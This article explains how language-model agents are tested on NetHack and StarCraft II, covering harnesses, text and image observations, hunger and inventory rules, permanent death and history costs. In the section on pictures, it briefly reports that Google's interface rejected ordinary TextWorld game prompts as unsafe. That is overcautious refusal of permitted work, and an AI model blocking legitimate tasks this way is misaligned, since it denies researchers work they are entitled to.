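# Testing language-model agents with NetHack and StarCraft II: what the games measure and what they miss

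## NetHack, StarCraft II and how a language model comes to play them

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software describes the state of a task to the model, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and describes the result. Researchers often test such agents on video games, which can run for thousands of steps and are scored automatically. Two games that recur in this work are NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that one person plays at a text terminal, and StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game from 2010 in which opponents build armies and fight in real time. Because their designers had human players in mind, every test depends on both a model and a *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its observations, memory, tools and permitted actions.

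### NetHack

In NetHack, the player steers one adventurer, shown as an @ sign on a grid of letters and punctuation marks. To win, the adventurer must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, take the Amulet of Yendor at the bottom, climb out, cross five very hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, *The NetHack Learning Environment*, 2020). Players call a win an *ascension* because the god makes the adventurer a demigod.

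The game builds most levels at random when the hero first arrives. A number called the *seed* determines the random generation, so researchers can reuse a seed to replay the same world or choose a new one to get a world no player has seen. The starting character also varies, from the Valkyrie, a capable fighter, to the much weaker Tourist, who starts with a camera and a Hawaiian shirt.

Much of the world is hidden. The map shows only what the hero has seen, some doors are secret, and a "pink potion" may help or harm, with an effect that changes from game to game. The rules also take years to learn. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa, who waits on an island partway down the dungeon and whose gaze kills instantly. A hero can survive by wearing a towel as a blindfold or by reflecting her gaze back at her with a mirror.

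Death in NetHack is permanent. A player can save a game and resume it later, but cannot restore a dead character and must start over in a new dungeon. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) attributes the game's difficulty for humans to permanent death, scarce information and very little room for error. It describes reading the source code to find out how to win as practically a rite of passage.

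Nothing in NetHack moves until the hero acts, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. The game counts time in turns. According to the community's NetHack Wiki, checking the inventory or rereading old messages takes no turns. A single "move far" command can take many. An agent's step count therefore differs from the game's turn count, and reports sometimes give only one of them.

Winning NetHack takes tens of thousands of turns. Küttler and colleagues say that an expert win takes that long and an average win takes hundreds of thousands of turns, but players' records show shorter games. According to NetHack Wiki's *Speed ascension* page, most first wins take between 50,000 and 100,000 turns, and a tenth of the winning accounts on one large public server have won at least once in under 24,450. The blogger Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that the first recorded win by a language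 model, GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026, took 37,140 turns.

### StarCraft II

In the usual match, two players start at different places on a map. Each commands one of three races: the human Terrans, the insect-like Zerg or the technologically advanced Protoss. The races have different units and buildings but win the same way. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) lists the stages: gather minerals and vespene gas, construct buildings that produce units, amass an army, and destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players call managing the economy and overall strategy *macro*, and controlling individual units in battle *micro*.

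StarCraft II players see only the parts of the map where they have units, and must send scouts to find out what the enemy is preparing. They may not learn whether a choice made in the opening minutes, such as which units to build, was right until the armies meet. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Küttler and colleagues estimate that a NetHack game is ten to a hundred times longer.

The main difference from NetHack is that StarCraft II runs in real time. It updates its simulation 16 times a second at normal speed and 22.4 times at fast speed, whether or not anyone gives an order. People typically make 30 to 300 actions a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 for short stretches. At fast speed, a language model that takes ten seconds to answer would give its order 224 updates late. An experimenter can pause the game while the model answers, but then the test no longer measures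 play under time pressure.

Most language-model experiments in StarCraft II use the game's built-in computer opponent, which has ten difficulty levels. The three strongest cheat by receiving extra resources or seeing parts of the map that a fair player could not. All ten follow handwritten rules, and Vinyals and colleagues warned that this makes their strategies narrow and easy to exploit. A win against a high level may reflect either good general play or an attack that the rules handle badly.

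### One cycle of the loop

An invented moment from early in a NetHack game shows how the parts fit together. A dwarvish Valkyrie has walked into a room and met a jackal:

```
 ------------
 |..........|
 |..@d......+
 |.......>..|
 ------------
```

The @ is the Valkyrie, the d is the jackal, the > is a staircase down and the + is a door. The harness turns this into an *observation*, the information about the game that the agent receives at one step. Here it consists of the map and a few sentences: a jackal is next to the hero, to the east; a staircase down is to the south-east; the hero has 14 of 16 hit points; and the latest message is "The jackal bites!" The harness puts the instructions and permitted commands before the observation, adds some recent history, and sends everything to the model. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) built their NetHack agents this way in *Up and Down the Abstraction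 Ladder*, with a limited history and the current observation in each prompt.

The model may first write out some reasoning, for instance that a jackal is weak enough to fight before heading for the stairs. It ends with one command, "east". Walking into a monster attacks it, so this command attacks the jackal. The harness converts the command into a *primitive action*, the smallest command the game accepts, and the game works out the result. The jackal dies, so the next observation has no d on the map and includes the message "You kill the jackal!" The model then chooses again. An *episode* is one whole game, from the start to death, victory or a step limit, and a long one contains thousands of these cycles.

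Suppose the model had answered "attack the jackal" instead, which is not on the list of commands. The harness described in *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) would return an invalid-action message to the model, play a default such as waiting or stepping north, and log the error. The jackal would get an extra attack, so an agent can lose hit points because of clumsy phrasing even when its plan is sound.

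Some harnesses offer commands that each carry out many primitive actions. Cupiał and colleagues wrote pieces of code for this, which they call *skills*. When their agent chooses "explore", the code moves the character until it finishes or something unexpected happens.

### The software underneath

The main research interfaces to both games predate language-model agents. Researchers built them for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward over a very large number of attempts. Küttler and colleagues, for example, trained their NetHack players for a billion steps each. A language model usually gets no such practice and has to rely on its instructions and whatever its general training text contained about NetHack or StarCraft.

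Facebook AI Research and several universities released the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) in 2020. It runs the real game with the rules unchanged and connects it to Python. At each step, a program receives grids of numbers for the map, along with the hero's statistics, the current message and the inventory. The program then returns one of 93 actions, made up of 16 movements and 77 commands such as eating, kicking or praying. NLE also lets researchers control the random seeds. The release listed on PyPI's *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)* page, version 1.3.0 of April 2026, runs NetHack 3.6.7, although NetHack 5.0.0 came out in May 2026. Language models work with text, so most text-based tests add the NetHack Language Wrapper, a 2023 program that turns NLE's numbers into sentences and turns words like "north" back into numbered actions.

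A full game tests so many abilities at once that it is hard to tell why an agent failed. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan et al., 2021) therefore introduced a kit for building small custom tasks from NetHack's own monsters, objects and rules. A task may only require the hero to find a way through corridors, or it may put a river of lava in the way and leave a useful object nearby.

For StarCraft II, DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, released PySC2 in 2017. It presents the battlefield as a stack of simplified picture layers showing terrain height, unit type, hit points and so on. Its roughly 300 kinds of action imitate what a person does with mouse and keyboard, such as dragging a rectangle around some soldiers. The open-source library python-sc2 uses the same Blizzard interface but represents each unit as an object in a Python program, which can give the unit orders directly. A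 list of units is easier to turn into text than a stack of pictures. Vinyals and colleagues saw a risk in unit-by-unit control, because a program can then issue orders faster than any human could.

BALROG (Paglieri et al., 2024) is a suite of six games with a common harness for language models. It separates the model from the prompting method, so researchers can change one while keeping the other fixed. By the paper's estimates, the games differ enormously in length and difficulty.

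| Game in BALROG | What the player does | Turns to complete | Time for a human to master |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | follows short instructions on a grid | about 10 | seconds |
| TextWorld | explores rooms and handles objects through text | about 100 | minutes |
| Baba Is AI | solves puzzles by rewriting their rules | about 100 | hours |
| MiniHack | completes small NetHack tasks | about 100 | hours |
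| Crafter | gathers, builds and survives in a simple Minecraft-like world | about 1,000 | hours |
| NetHack | plays the full game | 10,000 to 100,000 | years |

Each game yields a score from 0 to 100. The NetHack score, called *progression*, depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the hero reached.

### Why evaluators use games

A StarCraft II match ends with a winner and NetHack records how deep the hero went, so nobody has to read thousands of pages of transcript to decide whether the agent did well. Vinyals and colleagues add that the designers made these games to be hard and interesting for people, which stops a researcher from quietly shaping the challenge to suit an algorithm. That protection is only partial, because the researcher still writes the harness.

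The length of NetHack matters as much, because an agent's early decisions affect it for a very long time. When Paglieri and colleagues introduced BALROG, they observed that existing agent tests involved no more than a few dozen exchanges between model and task, while many realistic jobs need far more. Kenny values NetHack for a related reason, which is that an agent can explain the right move and still fail to make it.

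NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, which guards against memorised solutions. Küttler and colleagues point to Go-Explore, a method that beat the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by storing sequences of actions that led back to places it had already reached. This method works only if the game responds identically every time, and NetHack does not. StarCraft II offers less protection against memorisation. Its simulation is mostly deterministic and a published map looks the same in every match, so variety has to come mainly from the opponent. Even in NetHack, the rules stay the same across dungeons, so an agent can still use memorised facts, such as that a mirror works on Medusa.

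NLE also runs quickly, at about the speed of the standard Atari test environment, and many copies can run side by side. When a language model plays, the main expense is the model calls. Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 models that chose NetHack commands one at a time. An average episode used 6.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and cost an estimated $4.35.

Researchers also hope that games can stand in for other settings. The reinforcement-learning researcher Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, calls games microcosms, meaning isolated and measurable settings that contain some of the difficulties an agent would meet elsewhere. How many of those difficulties an experiment retains depends on its set-up.

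### Four questions for any result

"The model reached dungeon level 10" can describe very different achievements. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that plans through ready-made, meaningful commands gets help that a player with only a keyboard and mouse does not. The rest of the set-up matters too, so a reader should ask what the agent saw, what it could do, how the researchers scored it, and what it already knew.

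Piterbarg and colleagues (2023) note in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that NLE's full observations are far richer than the human player's screen, where symbols are more ambiguous. An agent that receives an exact label for every monster has less to work out than one that receives only a letter such as *d*.

The same model can get different results depending on which actions it is allowed to take. Cupiał and colleagues found that average progression across the 14 models they tested nearly tripled when the models used a library of 78 skills instead of single commands. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues had already asked anyone reporting an NLE result to state which actions were available and which sequences the programmers had coded by hand.

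Scores also need to be interpreted with care, because NetHack awards points for killing monsters and collecting gold, yet expert players can win while keeping their points low. The number of attempts matters too, since one lucky game out of fifty is weak evidence of how an agent usually plays.

Prior knowledge is the hardest of the four to establish. NetHack's source code is public, and decades of guides and wiki pages explain its secrets, so a model may have seen this information in training or may look it up during play. A model may also know something and still fail to use it when playing. When Paglieri and colleagues asked GPT-4o about rotten food in NetHack, it correctly identified the danger, but it often died from eating rotten food when it played the game.

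## What hunger, inventory and permanent death test

An agent that dies from eating rotten food in NetHack may not have known the danger, may not have noticed it, or may have left itself nothing better to eat. The game's rules on food, possessions and death test different abilities, and readers need to know those rules in some detail to work out which ability failed.

### Hunger

Every hero has a nutrition score that starts at 900 and normally falls by one point each turn. The player sees a word for the current state instead of the score, and no word at all in the normal range. NetHack Wiki's *Nutrition* page gives the thresholds:

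| Nutrition | State | Effect on the hero |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or more | Satiated | chokes on starting any further meal |
| 1,000 to 1,999 | Satiated | may choke to death on finishing a meal that brings the score to 2,000 |
| 150 to 999 | Not hungry (no word appears) | no harm |
| 50 to 149 | Hungry | no harm yet |
| 0 to 49 | Weak | loses some strength |
| Below 0 | Fainting | falls unconscious at random |
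| −100 − (10 × constitution) | Starved | dies |

A hero with a constitution (toughness) of 18 starves when nutrition falls to −280. A hero who eats nothing becomes Hungry after about 750 turns and Weak after about 850, and starts fainting after about 900. Fighting makes all this happen sooner, because each attack uses an extra point of nutrition. Amulets and most rings use another point every 20 turns while the hero wears them.

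The standard remedy for hunger is the food ration, the most common food in the dungeon. It provides 800 points of nutrition and takes about five moves to eat, according to NetHack Wiki's *Food ration* page.

Prayer is the emergency remedy for hunger. NetHack Wiki classes being Weak or worse as a "major trouble", and a prayer that cures it sets nutrition to 900. That is slightly more than a ration provides, and prayer adds no weight to the inventory, but the hero cannot pray often. A hidden counter starts at 300, falls by one each turn and rises with each prayer. According to the wiki's *Prayer* page, a hero in major trouble can pray safely once the counter is at 200 or less, provided the hero's luck and standing with the god are not bad. Praying too early lowers luck by three points and brings divine punishment. Prayer never helps in Gehennom, the underworld in the lower part of the dungeon.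 A prayer can also rescue a hero who is close to death in a fight, so an agent that prays for food may be unable to pray safely when a monster corners it.

A hero with one ration and one prayer who finds no other food can last roughly 2,500 turns before becoming Weak with no remedy left. An agent that dies in a fight at turn 1,000 has therefore faced little pressure to find food.

A full game is much more demanding. At the basic rate, a game as long as GPT-6 Astra's 37,140-turn win would use 37,140 points of nutrition. The hero starts with 900, which leaves 36,240 to find, or about 45 food rations at 800 points each. A Valkyrie starts with one or two rations. This is an estimate for scale, not a record of what Astra ate.

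Carrying 45 rations would leave the hero little room for anything else. At 20 units each, they weigh 900. NetHack Wiki's *Encumbrance* page gives a hero's capacity as 25 × (strength + constitution) + 50, up to a maximum of 1,000. A hero with 18 in both has a capacity of 950, which leaves 50 units for weapons, armour and everything else, and a single pick-axe weighs 100. Above capacity the hero is Burdened and moves at three-quarters speed. At one and a half times capacity the hero is Stressed, moves at half speed, cannot climb stairs and loses an extra point of nutrition every other turn, so hoarding enough food to become Stressed makes the hero hungry faster.

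Eating the surplus in advance does not work either, because one ration takes a new hero's nutrition from 900 to 1,700, and finishing a second would take it past 2,000 and cause choking. Lembas wafers provide the same 800 points at a quarter of the weight, but they make up only 2% of randomly generated food, according to NetHack Wiki's *Comestible* page.

A player therefore has to eat along the way, mostly from the fresh corpses of monsters, and keep a small reserve of food that does not spoil. This means tracking a quantity that changes slowly and planning for it before anything goes wrong. The player also has to pay attention, because "Weak" appears only 100 turns after "Hungry". An agent whose "explore" skill uses dozens of turns per decision may see the "Hungry" warning only once or twice.

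### Items

The inventory has 52 slots, lettered a to z and A to Z, according to the NetHack Wiki. To eat, an agent sends the eat command and then enters the food's letter at the prompt. Even when eating is the right decision, entering the wrong letter can waste a turn or use up the wrong item.

Players cannot recognize many items by sight because NetHack shuffles the appearances of potions, scrolls, rings, wands and several other kinds of item at the start of each game, according to NetHack Wiki's *Randomized appearance* page. The hero can find out what a potion does by drinking it, but NetHack Wiki describes safer methods. Shop prices narrow down the possibilities, and the cheapest scroll is always the scroll of identify. Human-like monsters drink helpful potions and throw harmful ones, so watching them gives clues. The player can then name the item type as a note for later.

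To identify an item, an agent must form a guess, choose a test that uses or risks little, and remember the result. But the useful tests are the same in every game, so a model that learned them from guides only has to apply a known procedure, not invent one as a newcomer would.

Whether an item is cursed is also hidden. A hero who puts on cursed armour or wields a cursed weapon usually cannot remove it. NetHack Wiki's *BUC* (blessed, uncursed, cursed) page reports that about 13% of randomly generated weapons and 90% of rings of hunger are cursed. An agent that tries on an unknown ring may therefore get stuck with one that makes it use food 50% faster. Dropping the ring on an altar first would reveal the curse with a black flash.

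NetHack almost never shows what an item weighs, according to NetHack Wiki's *Weight* page. The player has to know the weights or wait for a message that the load has become too heavy.

Some items matter only thousands of turns after the hero finds them. A lizard corpse provides just 40 points of nutrition, but it never goes bad, and eating it can save a hero who is turning to stone. An agent that eats whatever it has when it becomes hungry will use up the corpse and won't have it if it later starts turning to stone.

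Candles are part of a longer plan. To reach the level that holds the Amulet of Yendor, the hero must perform a ritual with three unique objects. One is a candelabrum, which must hold seven candles, according to NetHack Wiki's *Invocation ritual* page. The hero may pass a lighting shop in Minetown, a settlement near the top of the dungeon, tens of thousands of turns before needing them. The candelabrum is at the top of a tower in Gehennom, according to NetHack Wiki's *Candelabrum of Invocation* page. Since version 3.6.0, that tower has always contained some candles, so forgetting to buy them does not ruin a current game. In earlier versions, nothing guaranteed that seven candles would appear anywhere, according to NetHack Wiki's *Light source* page.

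An inventory list at every step shows the agent that it still has the candles or the lizard corpse, but the agent has to use its notes or general knowledge of the game to recall why it kept them. Models have struggled even when the whole plan fits in a small area. In the MiniHack tasks that Paglieri and colleagues ran in 2024, no model completed the quests in which the hero must use an object such as a wand of cold to cross a river of lava.

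### Permanent death

Because nothing can restore a dead hero, a fatal mistake ends the game, whether it comes on turn 50 or turn 50,000. Good moves bring small gains, such as a better sword or one more level explored, and one bad move can undo them all.

If every decision carries the same independent chance *p* of a fatal error, the chance of surviving *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that avoids fatal errors in 99.9% of its decisions would therefore survive 5,000 decisions in about 0.67% of games (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

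| Chance of a fatal error per decision | Survives 1,000 decisions | Survives 5,000 | Survives 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.67% | under 0.001% |
| 0.05% | 61% | 8.2% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that makes a fatal error about once in 7,200 decisions has an even chance of surviving 5,000 decisions. Reducing the fatal error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the chance of surviving that long from under 1% to 61%, though the improvement would hardly show in a test of single moves.

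In the real game, the risk varies widely from step to step. Most steps down an empty corridor are harmless, while a few choices, such as whether to face Medusa without protection, can decide whether the hero survives. Many errors are also recoverable, since a badly wounded hero can retreat or pray, and the *p* in the formula should count only the errors that the agent fails to recover from. An agent can lower *p* by making fewer mistakes or by keeping a way out when it does make one, so permanent death tests caution and recovery as well as accuracy.

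Permanent death also makes it harder to learn by trial and error. In ordinary Minecraft, a dead character reappears, so a single run can contain hundreds of deaths. In NetHack, death ends the game, so an agent can use what it learned from a fatal mistake only if the harness carries that lesson into the next game.

### Crafter's simpler version

Crafter, the small Minecraft-like game in BALROG, also requires the player to eat and avoid death, but it hides much less information. At each step the BALROG harness lists health, food, drink and energy as numbers out of nine, so an agent that starves has been shown its food level falling. The player restores food, drink and energy by eating, drinking from a lake and sleeping, and the prompt lists the available actions and what they do.

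Crafter generates a new map each time and ends when health reaches zero, as *From Laws to Motivation* (2024) describes. Death is a smaller setback than in NetHack because an agent that dies keeps credit for the achievements it has already unlocked. Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), the paper that introduced Crafter, records how often an agent unlocks each achievement at least once in an episode. It combines the 22 percentages, *s*₁ to *s*₂₂, into one score:

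S = exp[(ln(1 + *s*₁) + … + ln(1 + *s*₂₂)) / 22] − 1

The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements, so an agent raises its score more by occasionally managing something new than by perfecting what it already does. Raising one success rate from 0% to 10% adds 23 times as much to the sum inside the brackets as raising it from 90% to 100%.

BALROG uses a simpler measure, the share of Crafter's 22 achievements that the agent unlocks. GPT-4o did best in the text-only version with 33%, or about seven achievements, while no model exceeded 2% progression in NetHack. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't directly measure the difference in difficulty. In Crafter, Paglieri and colleagues saw the models gather wood, drink and fight, but not build shelters against the monsters that come at night.

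Researchers disagree about how much planning Crafter requires. Paglieri and colleagues do not list long-term planning among the skills it tests. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, says Crafter keeps the challenge of long-horizon planning while simplifying the rest. *CrafterDojo* compares the game to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used for quick checks of image-recognition methods. Crafter does require steps in the right order, since an iron pickaxe needs a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. But the prompt lists these requirements, so the agent doesn't have to discover them.

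### Knowing the rule and following it

Paglieri and colleagues call the mismatch between what models say and what they do the "knowing-doing gap". To examine it, they asked seven models five questions about NetHack, outside any game:

- whether eating rotten food has consequences
- whether eating too much has consequences
- what happens when the hero goes up the stairs on level 1 (the game ends)
- whether to use a wand of invisibility on a monster
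- whether to pray to an angry god

They graded each answer by hand on whether it was accurate and whether the model concluded that a player should avoid the behaviour. Then they checked whether the same model avoided it when playing. If the situation never came up, they recorded no result for behaviour.

Rotten food shows the clearest gap between what the models knew and how they played. Five of the seven failed to avoid eating it, though all five had earned at least partial credit for concluding that it was a bad idea. Six models left the dungeon by the stairs and ended their games, but four of them had also drawn the wrong conclusion about this when asked, so their failure looks more like ignorance. Only GPT-4o and the largest Llama model had recognised the danger and left anyway. The two models that failed to avoid overeating had also drawn the wrong conclusion about it, although Paglieri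 and colleagues note that models died this way even when the prompt advised against it.

The test is limited because each model played only five games of NetHack. Also, a model asked "Are there any consequences of eating rotten food?" can guess from the wording that there are some, but it gets no such hint when it eats during a game.

The answer key also treats rotten food as potentially lethal in itself. NetHack Wiki distinguishes *rotten* food, which may confuse, blind or knock out the hero, from *tainted* corpses, which can cause deadly food poisoning. An ordinary ration more than 30 turns old has a one-in-seven chance of being rotten, and the hero finds out only by eating it. Eating an old ration in a safe place is often sensible, but eating an old corpse rarely is. A count of "ate rotten food" that combines rotten food with tainted corpses will include some reasonable decisions.

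These models date from 2024, and later ones play much better. The method remains useful because it compares knowledge and behaviour in the same model. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that memory or reinforcement learning might help close the gap between the two.

### Diagnosing a starvation death

An agent that starves may have failed to notice its hunger, failed to plan for it, or not known what to do about it. The final screen and score look the same in each case.

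| Cause | What the log would show | What a replay could test |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | "Weak" appeared in the observations and the agent had food, but it carried on exploring | State the hunger in a separate sentence. The agent now eats. |
| Not knowing | The agent mentioned its hunger but did not use a remedy it had, such as a safe prayer | Add the missing rule to the prompt. The agent now prays. |
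| Not planning | The agent noticed its hunger and knew the remedies, but had none left | Neither change helps. The replay has to start much earlier. |

To make this diagnosis, a designer needs the exact text the model received at each step, since the harness may have cut off the word "Weak". The log should also record the game turn, the hunger state, the full inventory, every meal and prayer, and ideally any food the agent saw but left behind. It should include both the model's reply and the command the harness sent, because an agent that tried to eat but gave an invalid letter had a different problem from one that never tried. Asking the model about the rules separately, as BALROG does, helps establish what it knew.

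To replay a game up to a chosen turn, the designer needs the random seed and the complete list of actions. Replays are worth the effort because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what affects its actions. The model may not mention hunger and still take it into account, or mention it at every step and do nothing about it.

Planning failures are the easiest to misread because the mistake can come long before the first warning. An agent that walks past fresh corpses between turns 200 and 700 sees no hunger message during that time. If it starves at turn 2,600, a log of its last hundred steps will show it doing everything it can to survive but won't include the corpses it failed to eat.

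## Turning the game into text and keeping its history

A language model's only information about the state of a game is what the harness puts in its prompt. The test's designer has to decide how to describe the dungeon or battlefield and how much of the game's history to include. Either decision can roughly double or halve a model's score.

### NetHack as numbers, characters or sentences

NLE's most basic output is a set of number grids. Küttler and colleagues explain that each has 21 rows and 79 columns, with one cell for every square of the map. One grid holds *glyphs*, numbers up to 5,991 that identify what is on each square, so a jackal and a little dog have different numbers. Other grids hold the characters and colours a human player sees.

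These grids suit reinforcement learning. A language model would need a lookup table with thousands of entries to make sense of the glyphs.

Agents that work from these grids also tend to miss menus. NetHack opens a menu when, for example, the hero takes something out of a bag or picks an object from a pile. According to the ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, most set-ups that don't use language leave some or all of the menu out of the observation. An agent that can't detect an open menu may try to move and select an item instead.

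The character map is the screen that human players see. It is already text, so a harness can copy it straight into a prompt.

The NetHack Language Wrapper turns the game's output into phrases. *A NetHack Learning Environment Language Wrapper for Autonomous Agents* (Goodger, Vamplew and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way to connect language models directly to the game. The wrapper gives the direction and rough distance from the hero of each thing in view. It also writes out the hero's statistics, the inventory and the latest message, including any open menu.

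The example below comes from the software's own page, PyPI's *Nethack Learning Environment Language Wrapper*. A Tourist, the @, has just started a game:

```
---------
.....@.%|
|...d...|
|.......|
|=......|
----+----
```

The next table sets the map's symbols beside the wrapper's phrases and adds each object's exact position, counted from the map.

| Symbol on the map | Wrapper's phrase | Exact position from the hero |
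|---|---|---|
| `d` | tame little dog, adjacent southwest | 1 west, 1 south |
| `%` | egg, very near east | 2 east |
| `=` | black onyx ring, near westsouthwest | 4 west, 3 south |
| `+` | horizontal closed door, near southsouthwest | 1 west, 4 south |
| `.` in the left-hand wall | doorway, near west | 5 west |

The map's symbols are ambiguous. The *d* could be a hostile jackal or the Tourist's own dog, and the difference matters because a hero who walks into her own dog normally just swaps places with it. The *%* could be many kinds of food, and the doorway looks the same as a square of floor. A plain-text map also drops the colours that help people tell monsters apart.

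The phrases settle all of those questions but are vague about distance. "Near" covers the ring and the door, which are four steps away, and the doorway, which is five. In a cramped fight, a difference of one square can determine whether one monster or two can reach the hero. The wrapper also groups the walls by direction, so the model has to work out the shape of the room.

BALROG's text-only version of NetHack includes both a language description and a map, because each supplies what the other lacks. Paglieri and colleagues say they added the map because NetHack is not meant to be played through language alone. Cupiał and colleagues still used the same combination in 2026.

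The wrapper can't be used on the large public collections of recorded games. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) notes that it needs NLE's full observations, but according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, those collections contain only the characters, colours and cursor position on the screen. Researchers who want to show a model examples of good play therefore have to generate new recordings that include the missing data.

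### Pictures

Many models can also read images. In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues tested seven such models with and without a picture of the current state. The picture came on top of the written description, except that in NetHack it took the place of the character map. These are the average scores across BALROG's games:

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% |
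| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6% | 14.9% |

Four of the seven models did worse with pictures, even though they had at least as much information in most of the games. Scores also dropped within single games, such as the puzzle game Baba Is AI, where GPT-4o fell from 34% to 19%.

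The two columns are not fully comparable, because TextWorld has no pictures and counts only towards the text average. This matters most for the two Gemini models, which scored zero in TextWorld because Google's interface rejected the prompts as unsafe. Without that zero, Gemini 1.5 Pro's text average would be 25.2%, about the same as its score with pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash's would be 17.6%, so it probably did worse with pictures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with pictures, but its three-point gain over text is small given standard errors of about two points on each average.

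NetHack contributed almost nothing to this result because its scores were too low to show whether pictures help. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists GPT-4o at 0.37% in both versions and most other models at zero in both.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the models had learned mostly from captioned natural images, which look very different from a grid of game tiles. The models also received only one image at a time, with earlier steps given as text.

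Newer models still read a grid of symbols better than a picture, but a picture is not always the worst format. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on Craftax, a much larger relative of Crafter with nine floors. It showed them the same 9-by-11 area around the player in three formats. The scores below are for the Sol version. Each is an average over five games, given as a share of the maximum reward.

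| Format | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol grid | one character per square, a legend and a status panel | 11.4% |
| Picture | the game's normal graphics | 3.7% |
| Coordinate list | a line for each of the 99 squares, such as "-3, -1: tree" | 0.3% |

The grid also did best with the other two versions of GPT-5.6. The list contains some details that the grid omits, such as the difference between grass and path. But the list runs row by row, so the square directly north of the player is 11 lines away from the player's square. The model has to rebuild the map from the numbers before it can plan a route.

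The grid's status panel also gave the player's absolute position on the floor, which the list did not, so some of the gap may come from that rather than from the layout. Unlike in BALROG's experiment, the picture here replaced the text, so this experiment doesn't test whether adding a picture to a good text description would still lower a new model's score.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared their symbol grids with the original formats in four of BALROG's games, using five models, and found further gains in several games.

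### StarCraft II as an ordered list

A StarCraft II battlefield is harder to draw as a grid of characters than a NetHack level. Units can stand between grid points, and each one has its own health, orders and abilities. Text interfaces therefore usually describe the battlefield as a list, which again makes it hard to show what is near what.

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SC2Arena, a test in which language models play full matches of StarCraft II. The model receives a list of its resources, its units and buildings, what each can do, the enemies in view and the latest commands. The designers made two changes to keep this list readable.

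Shen and colleagues first grouped the workers, because a player may have dozens that only gather minerals, and listing each one separately would make the important units hard to find. In their sample observation, a single entry covers 17 Probes, the Protoss workers, and gives their identification numbers and one shared state, "collecting resources automatically". The agent can still select a Probe by number to construct a building, but the entry doesn't show where each one is.

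They then ordered the remaining entries by distance. The list starts at the main base, and each later entry is the unlisted item nearest to the entry before it. The buildings in the sample observation show the result, with distances calculated here from the printed coordinates.

| Place in list | Building | Position | Distance from previous entry | Distance from main base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nexus (main base) | (47, 22) | – | – |
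| 2 | Pylon | (48, 19) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | Gateway | (43, 19) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Pylon | (41, 19) | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 | Gateway | (40, 15) | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| 6 | Pylon | (42, 13) | 2.8 | 10.3 |
| 7 | Cybernetics Core | (46, 13) | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 8 | Assimilator | (54, 25) | 14.4 | 7.6 |

Most items that are close together on the map are also close together in the text list. This helps because Protoss buildings need power from a nearby Pylon, and an agent can infer from the order which Pylon probably powers which Gateway. For the Terrans, the list puts a Barracks next to its attached Tech Lab, which lets the Barracks train advanced soldiers.

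The method breaks down in the last row, where the Assimilator, which collects gas, is listed after three buildings that are farther from the main base. It comes last because the chain started in another direction and never passed near it. A one-dimensional list can't keep every pair of neighbours together, so the agent still needs the coordinates.

Shen and colleagues say both changes improve play, but their experiment is too noisy to show this. When they removed the changes, a small model's win rate fell only from 55% to 47%, with error ranges of up to 21 points.

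The sample observation also has very little history. It includes the agent's last ten commands but only the enemies visible at that moment. If a scout saw an approaching army a minute ago and then died, the observation would no longer include the army, and the agent would have to remember it in some other way.

### How much of the past fits in a prompt

BALROG's standard agent sees its last 16 observations, though people who submit their own agents may change that number. A NetHack game can exceed 10,000 actions, so near the end of such a game the agent sees less than 0.2% of what has happened.

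The map makes up for some of this because it still shows objects the hero has seen on the current level. It does not show other levels, so if the hero left a food ration upstairs 50 steps ago, the prompt has no record of it.

The 16 observations are also incomplete. To save space, Paglieri and colleagues kept only the messages and the descriptions of the surroundings from earlier steps, and included the hero's statistics and inventory only for the current step. The agent can read that a jackal bit the hero three times but not how many hit points each bite took away. It can see that the hero is Hungry now but not when the hunger began, unless a message saying so is still among the last 16 observations.

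Including everything would be expensive. Suppose each observation contains *L* tokens and every prompt includes all observations so far. Over *n* steps the model reads

*L* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *L* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens.

An agent that keeps a window of 16 observations reads about 16 × *L* × *n* tokens over *n* steps, where *L* is the number of tokens in each observation. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that keeps the full history reads more than 300 times as much. Companies charge less for text that a model has just processed, often about a tenth of the normal price, but keeping the full history still costs much more.

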